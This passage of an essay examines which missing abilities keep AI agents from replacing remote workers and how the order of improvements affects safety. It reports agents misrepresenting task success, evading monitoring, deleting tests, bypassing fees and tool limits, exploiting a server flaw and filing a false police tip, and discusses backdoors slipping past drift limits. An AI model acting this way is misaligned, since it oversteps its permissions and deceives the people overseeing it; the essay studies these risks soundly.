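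In June 2025, when models were much weaker, Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Greenblatt disagreed with him about learning, but also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

But a halt would change what companies do with their existing models. A law firm now has little reason to adapt a model to each country, department and role, because a better general model will arrive within months. That investment would make sense if no better model were coming. Many podcasts might also settle for an editing model slightly worse than a good editor. More than a quarter of current jobs could then disappear, although employment could fall by less because some of the people who lost those jobs would find other work.

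### The indirect route through AI research

The improvement that would let AI replace the most remote work might be the ability to do AI research. This would directly replace very few workers, because AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, but AI that could do their job might then fix the weaknesses that keep it out of other jobs. Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. Another jump of that size might therefore improve memory, learning and taste together, even if nobody knew which of them was the main limit.

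Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures the ability they want and that a model can't cheat. Cindy Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI and that Patel skips it. Patel replied in November 2026 that good measures already exist besides the prediction of unseen text, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed out that breakthroughs on one task can help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images.

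Better training data might still require experts from every profession. To check, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without outside experts.

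Patel's reply works well for abilities that researchers can measure in an afternoon, but less well for what an editor learns by the hundredth podcast episode. Testing whether a new method produces an editor who understands the host after six months could take six months. An unfamiliar game is a reasonable quick substitute, but agents can already improve at games using only notes, and that hasn't made them good editors.

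Researchers also disagree about the size of the feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that AI could make enormous progress by using a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data more efficiently. Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that limits such as models' need for huge amounts of data would then "melt away".

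METR's finding favors Patel and Kokotajlo, since AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the finding concerns well-specified tasks, and the table rows with the most work contain the least well-specified tasks. If Patel is right, the ranking of fixes will matter for only a few years. On Erdil's median forecast, some of today's weaknesses could keep people in remote jobs for another 14 years.

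### An experiment that would rank the fixes

Most of the table is inferred, because nobody has given agents one missing ability at a time and measured the difference. Researchers could test this by having a competent professional provide a single ability, under strict rules, while the agent did everything else.

| Ability supplied | What the helper does | What the helper must avoid |
|---|---|---|
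| Memory | Quotes the client's earlier instructions when they apply | Interpreting them |
| Continual learning | Passes on lessons drawn from earlier jobs | Commenting on the current draft |
| Reliability | Points out unmet requirements and broken files | Judging quality |
| Judgment | Chooses between the agent's options and explains where work looks unprofessional | Adding facts about the client |
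| Communication | Supplies missing facts and answers questions | Assessing the work |
| Perception and software | Describes sights and sounds, and carries out the agent's commands | Suggesting changes |

One group of agents would get no help. Another would get only a second attempt, because some of the gain in Upwork's feedback study may have come from retrying. Clients would judge the results without knowing which group they came from. The researchers would count the pay for accepted work as well as the number of jobs, so that a large project wouldn't count the same as a logo. They would also record the helper's hours, since an agent that needs four hours of help with a five-hour job has replaced little labor.

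The experiment would have to be fairly large. If agents without help succeed on 20% of projects, researchers need about 290 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Six groups that each get a different kind of help, plus one that gets none, would need about 2,030 attempts in total, or 2,320 with the group that only retries. Giving every group the same projects would reduce the number of attempts needed.

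Switching each kind of help on or off at random for every attempt would require fewer attempts. About 580 could test all six kinds, because each kind would be present in half of them. This design could also reveal pairs that work only together, such as help with taste and help with reliability when a video is both dull and out of sync. But it measures how much each kind of help adds on average when other kinds are sometimes present, whereas the binding constraint depends on what each adds to agents as they are now.

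One-off projects would need only one round of testing. For repeated work, each agent should do at least 50 jobs for the same client, because a helper who supplies learning has little to pass on after only a few jobs. Open-ended roles are the hardest to test. An account manager's decisions may take a year to show results, and few firms would let researchers assign their clients at random.

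## How the order of improvements affects safety

The improvement that would let AI take over the most work may not be the safest one to make first. Better memory, learning, reliability, judgment and communication would each prevent some kinds of harm and make others more likely. The balance depends partly on what the agent can already do. For example, an agent that learns quickly but can't tell what its employer would allow may pick up bad habits as easily as good ones.

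### If agents learn on the job first

AI companies test a model's safety before release to help decide whether it is ready and which safeguards it needs (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). The results apply only if the model people use is the one the company tested, which is roughly true while the weights stay fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford AIGI, January 2026) points out that a test of a fixed model stays valid until the next version, but a model that learns in use starts to differ from the tested one as soon as it begins work.

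The first prediction in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, August 2026) is that this boundary between training and use will end. Patel argues that many proposed AI regulations assume a company finishes training a model and then releases it. He thinks it would be unwise to lock in such rules now, and that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense if governments want safety checks. That's a good reason for rules to cover models after release, but a weaker reason to delay all rules, because most models still have fixed weights and a law could require tests both before and after release.

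A company can currently finish a model's safety training just before release, and nothing changes the weights afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by researchers who study how to get AI to act as people intend, calls this the last-mover advantage of safety training. If the model learns at work, that learning changes the weights after safety training ends. The same weights store skills and safety training, so a model that forgets old skills could also forget to refuse dangerous requests.

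Ordinary users could cause such changes without meaning harm. Oxford AIGI imagines a coding assistant that refuses to explain a security flaw until the user says, truthfully, that they test security for a living. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it will gradually refuse less. Suppose 1,000 people object to a refusal, and 990 of them have a good reason. If the assistant gives in, all 1,000 will be satisfied, including the ten attackers, so their feedback won't show which requests it should have refused.

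A job can also reward bad values. The alignment essay points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. An AI podcast editor that learned from audience figures might start to choose misleading clips. The essay also expects agents to reflect on conflicts between their goals, such as being helpful and being honest, and to save their conclusions, though it acknowledges that several other researchers disagree. These claims about agents are predictions, since no leading model yet learns from its work in this way.

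Patel also predicts that companies will have to change their alignment methods completely, because most current methods try to make a fixed set of weights behave well. Chan makes the same point in a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. Patel compares the new problem to raising children, who go out and learn things their parents didn't choose. Parents can only hope they have taught enough common sense and basic values beforehand.

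Copies of a model could also gain ability quickly by pooling their experience. If 10,000 copies each did accounting for eight hours, they would gather 80,000 hours of experience in a day, or about 40 working years. Many would learn the same lessons, so this would be worth less than one person's 40-year career. But a model could still become much more capable soon after its last safety test. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports that Patel said in July 2025 that a model learning at once as an accountant, a programmer and a researcher would in effect be a superintelligence.

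Pooling also lets one malicious user try to harm everyone who shares the model by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Patel thinks that merging lessons from many users may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but that developers will eventually manage it.

If copies mostly learn separately, they will become more different from each other, which is Patel's third prediction. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all trained on roughly the same data. In the spoken version on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called greater diversity a net good. Diversity would make one flaw less likely to affect every agent at once, but evaluators would have many more models to test. Copies will be less diverse the more they pool their lessons.

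Learning could make agents safer too. When an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could correct it the same day through training, which may be more robust than adding another line to its instructions. The developer could also give it a little character training each day to reinforce its values. But according to the alignment essay, a method that teaches job skills well may not teach good behavior equally well.

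### If memory comes first

An agent with a good memory can keep its promises and explain what it did and why. OpenAI's software removes a model's reasoning from its context after the model answers, so the model may no longer have the relevant record if someone questions it later. According to the alignment essay, better memory should improve such explanations if the agent is honest.

A person or another AI can also easily check memories stored in plain text for signs of trouble and delete the bad ones. Oxford AIGI says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights, and compares doing so to brain surgery.

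But memory preserves bad ideas as well as good ones, such as the false rule that ruined Claude Opus 5's gem game. An agent with memory could resume a harmful plan the next day instead of losing it when the session ends. If many agents share a memory, one could also pass the plan to the others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that this danger will grow as companies give agents more lasting memory. It notes that AI companies' reports on particular models, apart from Anthropic's on Claude Mythos, hadn't explicitly discussed the danger.

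Storing what an agent learns as text is riskier in one way than storing it in weights. If everything the agent has learned is in a few files, it could copy them and start a new agent with the same goals, without stealing any weights.

Memory also makes tests less informative, even if the weights never change. An agent that has worked somewhere for six months has notes on hundreds of connected events. According to the alignment essay, testers could write as many false memories, but would struggle to recreate how one event led to another. Good memory would therefore make training and use less distinct even before continual learning arrives.

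### If reliability comes first

A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, so its employer has less reason to check its work. If an agent does $N$ jobs, makes a serious mistake on a share $e$ of them, and reviewers catch a share $r$ of those mistakes, the number that get through is

$$H = N e (1 - r).$$

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 10 of 100 jobs and reviewers catch nine of them, so one gets through. If a better agent makes only two such mistakes but the employer stops checking, both get through. The better agent makes a fifth as many serious mistakes, but they do twice as much harm. If the employer also gives it ten times as much work, 20 mistakes will get through.

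Review also catches dishonest reports, which an agent can make even if it does the rest of the job well. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent that was asked to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert and marked the job as done. Others added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it.

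An agent that rarely gives up can also go further than its user expects. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in a program, then leaving the room. A few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on Willison's computer, although nobody had told it to control a browser. This caused no harm, but such persistence is riskier when the agent is using other people's computers.

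### Judgment and Claude's actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes several such cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, obtained data without the required access token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

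In most of the cases, Claude couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On July 18, its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" but left the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost 12 weeks later.

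Of the five capabilities, these cases best illustrate a lack of judgment. A careful employee would know that a fee is a reason to stop or ask, and that a practice form doesn't belong in a murder investigation. The cases also show some failure to communicate, since Claude could have reported that it was stuck. They don't show that the models needed better long-term memory or the ability to learn, because nothing in the published accounts depended on an earlier session. They also don't show errors building up over a long task. A more reliable agent with the same judgment might have gotten around even more restrictions.

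Better judgment might not be enough either. Some of the agents Zhang studied reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, and then quietly disabled it. An agent needs to be willing to stop as well as able to tell when it should. The people who designed the Philadelphia test also made a mistake by sending a model to random live websites with permission to act.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common such behavior is, because the company didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of sessions it reviewed or the share that went wrong (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Tests may also exaggerate the problem. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in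 comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results a lot. So even with fixed weights, test results are an imperfect guide to how a model will behave at work.

Better judgment is dangerous because it would speed up AI research, where choosing what to try is one of the main things people still do better than agents. An agent needs judgment both to drop a weak experiment and to leave a police form alone, but it could be good at one and bad at the other. Developers have a commercial reason to train the research skill first, and they can measure it more easily. Rewarding an agent for stopping is harder, because an agent rewarded for every stop will give up too often.

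### If communication comes first

An agent that communicates well gives people a chance to step in. If Claude had written "I can't get this data without paying a fee", a person could have paid the fee or changed the task.

But an agent that understands what people want to know may also be better at telling them what they want to hear. An agent trying to get its plan approved could describe the risk in a way that won't worry a busy manager. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists steering a human coworker among the ways agents may pursue their own aims against a user's instructions.

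Some evidence also suggests that models can influence people for such purposes. The alignment essay cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that encourage users to bring them back in new chats and to share prompts that let others do the same. It also notes that people who work in sales or negotiation often become better at manipulation, and an agent that learned from closing deals might too. None of this shows that agents become more manipulative when they learn to ask better questions. Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding agents for reports that turn out to be accurate rather than for reports that readers like.

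### Whether anyone can choose the order

If the order matters this much, developers might try to improve judgment and honest communication before they improve learning. They already have some control over which skills improve. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it limited some AI research skills while training the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The model improved overall but stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5 at designing language models and making AI chips run more efficiently.

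This shows that a developer can hold back a narrow set of skills, at least for one generation, but not that it could hold back something as broad as learning or judgment. Models' abilities often improve together, and a good learner would pick up some judgment from its employer.

Holding back a model's skills can also make users trust the company less. Anthropic originally limited Fable 5's help with AI development without showing users when it did so, and reversed this after researchers objected. Breunig reports that some users now accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects.

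Most of Patel's other predictions are about commercial pressure to release learning agents early. A company with the best model will attract more users, whose feedback will improve the model, so a lead will be worth more. Companies will also want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't offer it to the public until June, and a rival that released a worse model in February would have gained four months of experience.

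Customers will find it hard to leave, because a new AI would know nothing about their business. Patel expects AI companies to charge more as a result. He also expects them to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from customers who refuse. Finally, he predicts that big organizations will benefit most from having their own weights. A company can run a set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at once, and Patel estimates that one person with a private version might need over 100 times the computing power for the same work. If mainly big organizations have their own weights, inspectors would at least have fewer versions to check.

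The alignment essay is less certain that companies will rush. It considers them somewhat unlikely to release agents whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can read, especially if agents that learn through text can do most office jobs. Companies might keep the riskier agents for internal use and release a fixed snapshot whenever they finish testing one. If testing took a week, the public version would be only about a week behind, which would ease the pressure that Patel describes. But the untested agent would be working inside an AI company, perhaps on AI research. The essay also expects open-source developers to release agents that can change without limit, which could push companies to do the same.

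Another option is to keep testing models after release. Patel suggests regular inspections, and Oxford AIGI makes several other proposals. All of them would help, but each would miss something:

| Proposal | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly or quarterly inspections | Lasting changes in ability or behavior | Harm between inspections |
| A limit on how far the model may drift before a new test | Large overall changes | A backdoor that affects very few requests |
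| A log of what the model learned | The cause of a known problem | Problems nobody has noticed |
| A fixed component for safety that doesn't learn | Loss of safety training | New dangers the component wasn't trained for |
| Checks on the parts of the network that produce refusals | Damage that hasn't yet affected behavior | Parts that researchers haven't identified |

At Cursor's fastest pace, an update every five hours, a model would go through more than 400 versions between quarterly inspections. A limit on drift would respond faster, but developers would have to choose what to measure. If $d(x)$ is the change in a model's response to request $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, they might limit the average over $n$ requests:

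$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i) \leq \delta.$$

A backdoor that affects one request in a million would raise this average by at most a millionth, so it could easily stay under the limit.

Oxford AIGI also warns that a model that keeps learning could learn from the tests how to pass them. A developer can largely avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. The checks on a model's internals will take longer to develop, because researchers don't yet have good methods for tracking a network's parts as it learns. A more immediate option, from *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, is to make text-based learning more useful, so that companies have less reason to change the weights. But if Patel is right that notes can't replace learning, companies that rely on text will have worse agents, and their competitors will still have a reason to change the weights.

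### Whether slower replacement buys time

The longer agents lack an important capability, the more time people have to prepare for agents that have it. Oxford AIGI thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly far off for leading models, which leaves time to develop new tests, theory and rules. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume, so this time could be short.

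But weak agents can do harm too, especially if many people use them. The model that sent the false tip was small. At the rates Zhang found, a company that ran 1,000 coding sessions a week could expect agents to seriously misrepresent their success about 20 times a week. An agent with poor judgment is also more dangerous when its employer has stopped checking its work, which can happen long before an agent can replace a whole employee.

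Mistakes by weak agents give developers a chance to learn before the stakes get higher. Anthropic responded to the cases in its report by changing its training, switching off live internet access in internal evaluations and building a monitoring tool. It says the tool blocked every one of those cases, but that is an easy test, since the company already knew what to look for.

Delaying a capability helps only with dangers that depend on it. Without continual learning, agents can't learn on the job, so their copies can't pool months of experience in a day. But an agent with fixed weights can still submit a false police tip. Such agents also already do much of the work of AI research, and if that research solves continual learning, the delay will be shorter than people expected.
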